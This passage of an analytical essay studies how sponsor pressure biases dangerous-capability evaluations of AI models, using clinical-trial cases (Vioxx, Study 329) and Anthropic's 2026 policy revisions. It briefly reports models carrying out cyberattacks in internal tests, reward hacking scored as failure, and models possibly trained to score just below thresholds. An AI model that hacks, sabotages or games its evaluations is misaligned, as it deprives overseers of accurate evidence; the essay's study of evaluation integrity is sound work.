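Studies that compare whole trials have found much less bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment. For outcomes that depended on an observer's judgment, the ratio of estimated effects in unblinded trials to those in blinded trials was 1.01, which is almost no average difference. The range of uncertainty, from 0.86 to 1.18, excludes an average distortion as large as 36%. Hróbjartsson co-wrote both this study and the earlier one that found a larger effect.

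Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that comparing separate trials can miss the effect of blinding, because blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways and published articles often describe blinding too vaguely to classify. Trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients avoid most of that problem. A broader review, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), therefore reported moderate confidence in comparisons within trials and low confidence in those between trials. But trials that use both kinds of assessor are unusual, and their organizers may have chosen outcomes where they already suspected bias. Unblinded assessors probably distort results substantially when the outcome leaves a lot to judgment, as many AI thresholds do, but probably not in trials in general.

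### Blinding and side effects

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, asked the same question about side effects. From 10,069 trials, they kept those they could match closely on the drug, the dose and the control treatment. When patients knew what they were taking, the odds ratio for harm was 0.68 times as high as in blinded trials, and the figure was the same when the doctors and nurses knew. A drug that doubled the odds of a side effect in a blinded trial would therefore appear to raise them by only about 36% in an unblinded one.

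This is a little surprising, since patients who know they are taking a new drug might be expected to watch for side effects and report more of them. The result also held for objective outcomes, which suggests that it came partly from what people did, such as dropping a drug or adding another treatment, and not only from what they reported.

Blinding the outcome assessors made no difference, with a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.94 to 1.07) across 858 trials. Xu and colleagues explain that patients and their doctors usually report side effects directly, so an assessor who receives the record later can add little. Blinding that assessor may prevent further bias but "cannot easily remove bias that has already occurred earlier at source". Some trials may also have blinded assessors only when they assessed benefits, not side effects.

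The results for patients and doctors come from about 80 trials each, and the unblinded trials tended to be older and larger, so the 0.68 is much less certain than the 1.00. If the pattern is real, it matters for AI evaluation because the people who prompt the model and choose its tools produce the record that everyone else judges. An impartial reviewer of that record would be in the blinded assessor's position.

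### Do sponsors' trials find less harm?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

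The review's evidence is weakest on harms, the question that matters most for AI evaluation. It reports "similar" results on harms, which is easy to misread. Industry studies were an estimated 1.37 times as likely to have favorable results on harm, slightly higher than the figure for benefits. But this estimate came from only four papers, and its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so industry studies could be a third less likely to look good on safety or almost three times as likely. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low quality. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier edition of the review, which covered 48 papers, found industry studies less likely to report harms.

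The review shows that good technique does not remove the sponsor's influence. Industry studies were more likely than others to have satisfactory blinding and were no worse on the other standard measures of quality, so their favorable results must have come from something those measures don't capture. Sponsors may, for example, have chosen a weak comparison drug or a convenient dose, or been selective about what to publish, without breaking any rule of trial conduct.

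Later research suggests that control of a trial matters more than who funds it. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. Studies that considered only who paid found no exaggeration, but those that considered whether the funder could have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting found that trials open to such influence exaggerated benefits by 12% on average. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they want others to confirm it. The result is relevant to AI evaluation because a developer that tests its own model controls all four stages.

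### Heart attacks in the rofecoxib trials

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. Its main selling point was that it was easier on the stomach than older drugs. To show this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000.

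The loss of evidence of harm began at the design stage. According to *Failing the Public Health*, a 2004 commentary on the affair, the trial's designers had not anticipated heart problems, so the trial collected incomplete data on them. The outside safety board consisted of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a statistician, but no cardiologist.

The VIGOR article also left out heart attacks in three patients on rofecoxib. According to CMAJ, Merck said these happened after a cutoff date fixed in advance. Fixing the cutoff in advance normally guards against bias because it stops researchers from choosing the date when the results look best. But editors at the journal that published the article later objected that the trial's cutoff for heart problems was a month earlier than its cutoff for stomach problems.

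*Expression of Concern*, by the editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), describes the effects of the omission. In the table, "aspirin patients" are those who should have been taking low-dose aspirin because of their heart risk.

| Patients | Heart attacks in the article's data, rofecoxib v naproxen | Relative risk | With the three omitted cases | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 v 4 | 4.25 | 20 v 4 | 5.00 |
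| Aspirin patients | 8 v 0 | no finite figure | 8 v 0 | no finite figure |
| Everyone else | 9 v 4 | 2.25 | 12 v 4 | 3.00 |

Adding the three cases barely changes the overall result, since the relative risk of 4.25 was already statistically significant. They mattered more for the claim that the difference was confined to people who should have been on aspirin, because all three occurred in the other group, which the claim implied had little added risk.

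The article's interpretation of the results probably did the most to obscure the harm. The article gave percentages instead of numbers of heart attacks and described the difference as a benefit of naproxen. Saying that rofecoxib patients had 4.25 times as many heart attacks is arithmetically equivalent to saying that naproxen patients had 76% fewer. But for naproxen to explain the difference, it would have had to protect the heart far better than aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or rofecoxib had raised it.

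Curfman and colleagues also reported that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three heart attacks by July 5, 2000, two weeks or more before they submitted the first of two revisions. Someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission. These facts are hard to explain as unconscious bias, at least for the people who knew.

Merck's defenders dispute how much it hid. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for the company, replied to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), by Harlan Krumholz and three coauthors. He pointed out that Merck had presented the later heart attacks at a public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meeting in February 2001, and that the journal's editor had known about them since that August. He also noted that all four authors had consulted for lawyers suing Merck. Both sides had money at stake, but the dates and counts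 come from documents and trial data that either could check.

ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial of rofecoxib, was affected as well as VIGOR. Its published report omitted some deaths, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. The report's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. Asked about one disputed death, he answered, "I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me." An outside AI evaluator who signs off on a developer's own test records would rely on the developer in the same way.

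Several smaller trials revealed the harm only when their results were combined. Yale Alumni Magazine's *No early warning system* recounts how Krumholz obtained Merck's raw data through the lawsuits and pooled the trials. Each might have shown one or two unexpected heart attacks, which anyone could attribute to chance. Krumholz argues that the pooled data would have shown the danger in 2001, three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

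### Suicidal behavior in Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, made by the company that is now GSK, against an older drug and a placebo in 275 adolescents with depression. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, using the company's full internal report and, for about a third of the patients, the original record forms. They concluded that paroxetine had worked no better than placebo and had caused serious harm.

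In Study 329, the harm was obscured mainly by how adverse events were coded. When a patient in a trial has a bad reaction, a doctor first describes it in ordinary words. Staff then translate the description into a standard term from a coding dictionary to count similar events together. The dictionary for Study 329 put suicidal thoughts and gestures under "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean moodiness. Keller's article listed five paroxetine patients under this term among the serious events, and mentioned suicidal thoughts only in brackets as an example. Le Noury's team recoded the original descriptions with a different dictionary and counted 11 paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-injuring behavior. Very few patients on placebo had such events.

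The article again played down the danger when it assigned causes to the serious events. It reported that the treating doctors blamed paroxetine for only one of those in the paroxetine group, a headache. Doctors who treat depressed teenagers expect some of them to become suicidal, so the illness is a reasonable explanation for any single case. Because the placebo group was just as ill, a difference between the groups is much better evidence of the cause than a doctor's opinion of each case.

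Study 329 was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. Blinding protected the original observations, but it didn't prevent evidence from being lost in a vague category. An AI evaluator who follows METR's usual rule of scoring cheating as failure could lose evidence of hacking skill in the same way.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. The researchers could not access most patients' original forms in the time they had, and some had previously criticized the drug or worked for lawyers suing its maker. But the FDA had already reached a similar conclusion from broader evidence. In 2004 it pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in young people and found suicidal thinking or behavior in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo. It then required a prominent warning on the labels.

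### Leaving a result out instead of adjusting it

In both cases, people mostly left out or relabeled unwelcome results rather than inventing false ones. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, looked for the same habit across behavioral ecology, the field they knew best. Researchers in that field often assign animals at random to treatment and control groups, then check that the groups were similar before the treatment, for instance in body size. They hope to find no difference, because a difference would cast doubt on the experiment.

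Chance alone should produce a statistically significant difference in 5% of such checks. Of the 250 articles that reported at least one check, about 12.5 should have reported a significant difference, but only four did. The shortfall is larger than it looks because the articles contained 510 checks, about two each, and Chuard's team counted an article as significant if any of its checks found a significant difference.

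Researchers could have produced this shortfall by leaving out checks with unwelcome results, or by adjusting the data until the difference was no longer significant. Significance here means a p-value below 0.05, so small adjustments would probably cause results to bunch between 0.05 and 0.10. Chuard's team found no such bunching, and fewer results in that range than between 0.10 and 0.15, so omission is the better explanation. They also estimated that up to 371 other articles had the data for a check but reported none, although they call this count subjective.

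The evidence against adjustment is not conclusive. Removing one unusual animal could move a p-value well past 0.10, and then no bunching would appear. Ecologists also have far less at stake than the developer of a failed drug or a delayed AI model. Still, the result is a reason for caution about bunching tests. These tests worked well on Gujarat's pollution auditors because the auditors had to submit a number for every plant. If evaluators can leave out a whole test, the results they report may look natural.

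### Trial registration

Trial registration is meant to make omissions visible. Before the first patient enrolls, the sponsor enters the trial in a public database, stating what it will compare, how many patients it will recruit, which outcome will determine success and when it will measure that outcome. The registry keeps a dated history of changes. After the trial, anyone can compare the entry with the published article, or see that none appeared.

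Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, but only two of the 25 published later did. Registration had become standard by then, and it was strongly associated with the change. Other things also changed over those decades, including improvements in ordinary care that left less room for a new treatment to help, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was due to registration.

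Registering a trial does not ensure that researchers report the outcomes they planned. In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or published plans. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, even though all five journals had endorsed rules against the practice.

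Registration also works less well for harms than for benefits, because nobody can register an unexpected side effect as an outcome in advance. A public entry for VIGOR could have shown whether the cutoff date was fixed beforehand, but not whether the date was sensible. Registration would have helped more with an early trial of a heart-rhythm drug in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* recounts that the researchers never published the trial. This class of drugs probably went on to kill about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. With a registry, outsiders would at least have known about the trial and could have asked for its results.

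### Blinded adjudication committees

An adjudication committee decides whether a suspected event, such as a heart attack, really occurred. Doctors at each hospital report suspected events, and trial staff collect the medical records and remove clues to which treatment the patient received. Two or more specialists then judge each case separately against a written definition, and the committee settles their disagreements. Only confirmed events count in the analysis.

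Having a committee judge outcomes instead of the local doctors seems to change little on average. Lee Aymar Ndounga Diakou and colleagues (2016) compared the verdicts of both in 47 trials and found the same estimated treatment effect, with a ratio of 1.00 between the two estimates. In many of those trials the local doctors were also blinded, so the committee had little bias to remove.

A committee usually sees only the cases that local doctors report, so it also misses any that biased doctors leave out. Suppose a side effect occurs in 100 patients on a drug and 50 on placebo, in groups of equal size. Unblinded doctors report 60% of the cases on the drug and 80% of those on placebo. A perfect committee would confirm 60 and 40, and the drug would appear to raise the risk by half instead of doubling it. If the committee makes mistakes, it can only remove events from the count, as happens when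 AI evaluators retest only their positive results. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded such committees from their study partly for this reason.

Adjudication works better if the committee also sees cases that nobody has flagged. Before its 2004 decision on antidepressants, the FDA had suicide experts organized by Columbia University reclassify events from the companies' trials without knowing who had taken which drug. The experts reviewed the events that the companies had labeled suicidal along with accidental injuries and other serious events, so they could add cases as well as remove them.

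An adjudication committee cannot control how others use its verdicts. Mayer says that outside experts adjudicated the heart problems in VIGOR without knowing which drug the patients took. The omissions and the naproxen explanation came afterwards.

### Independent data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee reviews a trial's results while the trial is running. The sponsor appoints outside doctors and statisticians to the committee and agrees with them on written rules. At set points, a statistician outside the trial team gives the committee the results for each treatment group. The sponsor and the trial's doctors stay blinded. The committee meets in private and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor makes the final decision, but would find it hard to justify ignoring a warning about patients' safety.

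The rules have to set in advance how strong the evidence must be, because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a committee checked five times and each time accepted any difference significant at the usual 5% level, it would find a false difference in about 14% of trials where the treatments were equally effective. Committees therefore usually require much stronger evidence at early checks.

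The best-known success is the case of rofecoxib. In a placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe, Merck was also testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the monitoring board recommended stopping the trial because of a significant increase in heart problems, and Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. Patients on rofecoxib had 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

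APPROVe was Merck's own trial, which shows that a company with a great deal to lose can still run a study that finds harm. Unlike VIGOR, it had a placebo group, so the difference could not be explained by a protective effect of the rival drug. But the published account was still too reassuring, because it reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. The journal corrected this claim in 2006, and its statistical consultant concluded that the data did not show shorter courses to be safe (NEJM Clinician, 2006).

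VIGOR also had a monitoring board, and the drug it tested stayed on sale for four more years. A board can assess only the comparison the sponsor has set up, and it usually disbands before the results are published. Stopping a trial badly can also undermine its evidence. ADAPT, a trial of similar painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, ended early in what Nissen calls unusual circumstances, and he argues that its data on heart problems therefore cannot be reliably interpreted.

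The evidence for monitoring committees consists mostly of cases like these. Researchers have not randomly assigned trials to run with or without a committee, and doing so would be hard to defend for dangerous drugs. The cases suggest that a committee is most useful when it sees the results before the sponsor does, because the sponsor then cannot reinterpret them first.

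## How thresholds and consequences can be designed to reduce the bias

Developers and lawmakers can reduce the pressure on evaluators by changing the obligations that follow a positive finding, even if the same people still judge the results. The pressure depends on how large those obligations are and how suddenly they begin.

### Notches and kinks

Economists call a threshold a notch if the total cost jumps there, and a kink if the cost starts from zero there and rises gradually. Suppose a tax takes 10% of a person's whole income once that income reaches $50,000. Going from $49,999 to $50,000 then adds $5,000 in tax, so people have a strong reason to report $49,999. If the tax takes 10% only of income above $50,000, the first dollar above it adds ten cents in tax, and hardly anyone would bother to hide that dollar.

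Most capability thresholds are notches, where a small difference in a measurement can cause a large change in obligations. Anthropic's policy treats AI progress as dramatically accelerated once its pace has doubled and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's August Risk Report described an acceleration of less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, but only 2 meets the policy's test. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

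An example shows how much the bias depends on the way required safeguards increase with the danger rating. Suppose evaluators rate models on a 100-point scale of danger, and honest ratings are spread evenly between 45 and 75. Understating a rating costs the developer an expected $1 million per point, given the chance of being caught. The developer understates whenever doing so saves more than it costs. Each of the three rules below can require up to $12 million of safeguards.

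| | One $12 million obligation at 60 points | Six $2 million steps, at 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 points | $0.4 million for each point above 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with understated ratings | 40% | 40% | None |
| Average understatement for those models | 6 points | 1 point | None |
| Safeguards owed per model, on average | $6 million | $7 million | $6 million |
| Share of owed safeguards avoided | 80% | 11% | None |

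Under the single obligation, the developer reports every model between 60 and 72 as just below 60. Under the six steps, it has an incentive to understate scores equally often, but only by a point or two, to avoid one small step. If any understatement also carried a fixed cost of $3 million, perhaps because a colleague might object, the developer would have no incentive to understate scores under the six steps, but it would still have one under the single obligation for models between 60 and 69.

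Steps and gradual rules can leave some models with too few safeguards. A model at 60 points gets $12 million of safeguards under the single obligation, $8 million under the steps and $6 million under the gradual rule. If models at that level need full protection, the steps would have to start at a lower score, which burdens safer models. Many safeguards are also hard to divide, and half of a security upgrade may not keep anyone out.

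### Early warnings and safety margins

An early-warning level triggers a light response, such as further testing, before a model becomes seriously dangerous. This makes a later finding of danger less burdensome, because the developer has already done some of the required work. Google reported that its models had reached early-warning levels in 2025, which suggests that developers will declare that a model has reached a threshold when the consequences are minor.

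Developers may then be tempted to treat each warning as routine, or to move the warning level once models reach it. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but no longer required the safeguards themselves. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had decided these abilities did not call for stronger protection. That decision may have been correct, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold because it was wrong or because changing it was convenient.

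A safety margin requires the full response earlier, which can offset a predictable bias. The evaluators in the earlier bell-curve example sincerely put the odds of danger at a third of what the evidence supports. A developer that wants to act at a 20% probability of danger can correct for this by acting whenever they report about 8% or more. But if the evaluators are unbiased, this margin raises the share of safe models that are flagged from 16% to 33%.

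People who know about a margin can also argue that a model just inside it is not really dangerous, and they will often be right. Each exception makes the next one easier to justify. Anthropic's original policy had a margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. The company dropped it in 2024, saying the science could not support such a precise figure. In its account of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the margin.

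### Exact tests or expert judgment

A threshold that names a test and a cutoff score leaves evaluators less room to explain away a bad result. In Murrie and Boccaccini's study, forensic experts favored their side less when they used the instrument that required less judgment. But an exact threshold shifts the pressure to which tasks evaluators choose and how much elicitation they do, and a developer may train its model to score just below the threshold.

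Exact rules also become outdated. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, and the 2024 revision replaced them with a written argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. The company said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger an alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found that testing every three months led teams to spend time running evaluations that they could have spent improving them. These are good reasons, but the change gave more weight to the kind of judgment that bias affects most. In the Opus 4.6 case, for example, a survey of such judgments decided the outcome.

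A compromise is to let evaluators use their judgment to declare a danger that the fixed tests missed, but not to overrule a positive result unless an outsider agrees. This would stop them from explaining away unwelcome results, but it would also cause more false alarms and give them a stronger incentive to choose easy tests.

Legal thresholds based on computing power are the most exact. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. A developer could stay below either threshold by training a slightly smaller model and using more computing power to run it. There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer doing this on purpose. A cluster of models just below a threshold would be a sign of it, but developers often keep their training figures secret, and they may have chosen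 smaller models to save money.

### Acting without a clear answer

Making the developer prove that a model is safe removes the incentive to skip the test, but gives the developer a reason to run a weak one. A strict standard of proof also means safeguards on many harmless models. In the bell-curve example, a developer that had to show a probability of danger below 5% would put safeguards on 41% of the safe models.

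With automatic safeguards, a developer decides in advance how to respond to unclear evidence, so nobody has to declare that the model is dangerous. This makes the decision to apply safeguards easier, and less embarrassing if they prove unnecessary. Anthropic handled Claude Opus 4 this way in 2025. However, the approach creates a new pressure to describe unclear evidence as clear, and this pressure grows with the cost of the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says it implemented the Opus 4 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, which probably helps explain why the approach worked.

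Anthropic later used the same idea for reports. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, because deciding whether a model could automate research had become more subjective than it liked. It is usually easier to judge whether a new model clearly surpasses an old one, and a developer launching a product rarely wants to deny that it does.

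If a company must finish a safeguard by a fixed date whatever its tests show, it can't avoid the work by finding no dangerous capability. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals introduced in 2026, has target dates of this kind. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a deadline of January 1, 2027 and met the goal on October 6, 2026.

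When obligations are tied to dated goals, the pressure affects which goals a developer chooses and when it decides they are complete. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison with the bug bounties and judged the result itself. The dates can also be wrong, since a dangerous capability may arrive a year before the safeguard or never arrive. Dates are therefore better suited to safeguards that a developer will almost certainly need, such as better security, than to a pause, which makes sense only if the danger is real.

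### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite is the clearest case of a developer reducing the consequences of a finding partly so that it would assess its models more honestly. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, but an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

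Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on February 24. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, the new version dropped the implied promise to pause. It also dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, along with the requirement to write a safety case once a model crossed it. Protection against theft by state hackers, which the old policy required at higher capability levels, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place.

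In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the old policy, the main question was whether a model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the required safeguards were ready. In a Risk Report, the company estimates how much risk remains from each threat after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must still state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but less now depends on that judgment.

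In its section on models with harmful goals of their own, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* builds its argument from eight numbered claims, each with its own degree of confidence. For example, it calls one kind of hidden problem "very unlikely" and rates some of the supporting arguments only "somewhat unlikely". A reader who doubts one claim can see which part of the conclusion depends on it, which is hard with a single pass-or-fail verdict.

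Graded conclusions also let a company admit to a small increase in danger. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one risk from "very low" to "low" after its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) says the company's same risk report disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. These disclosures show that the company was not hiding all bad news, but both followed actual incidents, which are harder to explain away than an ambiguous test.

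Risk ratings such as "low" have boundaries too, and crossing one of them still has consequences. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead mainly because its own models add little to that risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and the company must describe what it did to warn the public. This is a much smaller jump in consequences than a pause, but it still gives the people drafting the report a reason to avoid the word "high".

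Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Made clear that the automated-research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
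| 3.3, May 26 | Redefined the novel-weapons threshold as the ability to substitute for scarce experts |
| 3.4, July 8 | Redefined the automated-research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report; guaranteed the complete report to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance |

The two most demanding thresholds therefore changed within five months, one of them twice. Anthropic said the automated-research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A developer that can rewrite a threshold has less need to bias the evaluation, so outsiders have to examine threshold definitions as closely as evaluation results.

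The July rewrite made the threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in two, so it did not clearly favor Anthropic. It excludes the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. But it also counts a doubling of the pace that the company only expects, and it requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause.

### A positive finding under the new policy

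On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner found the statement in an amendment to the company's share-offering documents, filed eight days after an earlier version in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, not the overall trend.

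The declaration fits the argument for lighter consequences, since Anthropic made it less than nine months after reducing the consequences of such a finding. The old policy would probably have forced a long pause, while the new one requires work that the company had mostly planned already, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats.

But this is only one case, and other explanations are at least as good. The evidence of acceleration had become much stronger by November. The share offering also made it legally riskier to withhold the finding, at the same time as the policy made disclosing it less burdensome. Where the finding appeared points to the share offering as the explanation, since two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

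Readers also learned little about the basis for the finding, because the filing does not name the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects. A few days earlier, Anthropic had kept METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts for future models.

### Karnofsky's grey zone

Karnofsky argued for the rewrite partly by citing the pressure he had felt. He also argued that the original policy relied on a mistaken assumption about how evidence of danger would arrive. He and others had imagined that once a model crossed a single threshold, the company could show the world that the danger was real, and governments would act.

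A company can enter a "grey zone" in which it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in 2025 in assessing biological weapons risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but those tests could not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

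In the bell-curve example, suppose a developer can call a model safe only if the probability of danger is below 5%, while governments will act only if it is above 90%. About 48% of all models then fall in the zone between, including 75% of the dangerous ones. If the test separated safe and dangerous models twice as well, only about 7% of all models would fall there. Better tests would therefore remove much of the problem, whatever the policy.

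Karnofsky expected Anthropic to spend a long time in the grey zone. He argued that a company that paused alone on entering it would look alarmist, and that its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In his view, the pause would greatly harm the company and might not make anyone safer. He accepted that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but did not want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

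He also thought that public goals could motivate a company without a threat to stop its work. In his view, the old policy had achieved most of its results because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly committed to a goal. He wrote that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better chasing a personal best than a world record. He called it an open question whether the new Roadmap would have as much force as the old commitments.

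His best example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters, supports the policy rewrite less than it seems to. Anthropic built the filters under the old policy, when it treated them as a condition for launching new models. That success is evidence for making obligations achievable, but it may also be evidence for making them binding.

### What follows from an honest finding

Critics of the rewrite object that an honest finding is worth little if the company carries on as before. Williams and Freund, for example, argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved governments to act, but that a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable and then defended the release would not have the same effect. They also think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

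Their view still became more favorable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. Leaving the promise in place and using the escape clause would have created a different bias, toward arguing that each new model added little to the risk already in the world. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company published in such a structured way.

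Williams and Freund were also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023 might copy Anthropic by dropping their promises to pause, but not add the new reports. They suggested easy commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

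Events in November weakened the claim that a finding has no consequences without a binding rule. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is unclear whether the threshold finding contributed. The pause shows that a company can take a costly step after giving up its general promise to do so. It doesn't show that the company would do the same if a rival were about to overtake it, which is when a binding rule matters most.

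### When binding consequences are worth the lost accuracy

The developer in the earlier example detects 84% of dangerous models when the obligation is light and 54% when it is three times as costly. If the heavy safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from each model they cover and the light ones prevent 30%, the heavy rule prevents 49% of the total harm and the light rule only 25%. The light rule's higher detection rate does not make up for its weaker safeguards.

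The answer changes if someone other than the developer acts on the findings. If regulators impose the heavy safeguards on half of the models that the developer flags under the light rule, the light rule prevents 50% of the harm, slightly more than the heavy rule does. The case for lighter consequences therefore depends on someone being able and willing to act on what developers report. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said that governments had moved slowly and that safety had gained little traction at the US federal level. This helps explain why Anthropic did not want to pause alone, but it also gives less reason to expect that candid reports will lead to action.

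Binding consequences work best when test results are clear, the developer can meet the obligation, and its rivals face the same rule. Under those conditions, evaluators have little opportunity to bias the result and less reason to do so. The case for binding consequences is even stronger when the harm is irreversible, because a report that takes a year to persuade people comes too late to prevent it.

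Lighter consequences make more sense when the evidence is ambiguous and the developer judges its own models. The worst case is when the rule also demands something impossible, since the company will then probably avoid the finding or abandon the rule. The threshold for automated research met all three conditions in early 2026. The threshold for known biological weapons met only some of them, because the safeguards were affordable, and Anthropic kept that obligation.

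A developer can also combine both approaches, starting modest safeguards automatically when the evidence is unclear and requiring stronger proof for a heavier response. The decision on the heavier response would still create a notch, and the developer would still have a stake in it. Anthropic's policy says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

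## Separating evaluators from the consequences of their findings

Developers can also leave the obligations unchanged and have people who won't bear them judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. These evaluators may be only partly independent, though, because a developer can give up control of some steps in an evaluation and keep the rest. An outside group that publishes freely may still depend on the developer to invite it back, and a government-funded group may get only a few days with the model.

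### Who controls each step

| | Internal team | Invited outside evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Government institute | Evaluator assigned from a pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer | Government, though the developer usually decides whether to take part | Fund administrator |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer, in some cases | Developer, in some cases | Taxpayers | Developers, through compulsory fees |
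| Who sets access and time | Developer | Developer | Developer, at close to an employee's level | Developer, unless a law says otherwise | Oversight body, with an arbitrator for disputes |
| Who interprets the result | Developer | Evaluator, then developer | Evaluator, then developer | Institute, then developer | Evaluator |
| Who decides what follows | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer or a regulator | Regulators and courts, where they have the power |
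| Who may publish | Developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | Evaluator issues a public statement; the full report stays confidential |

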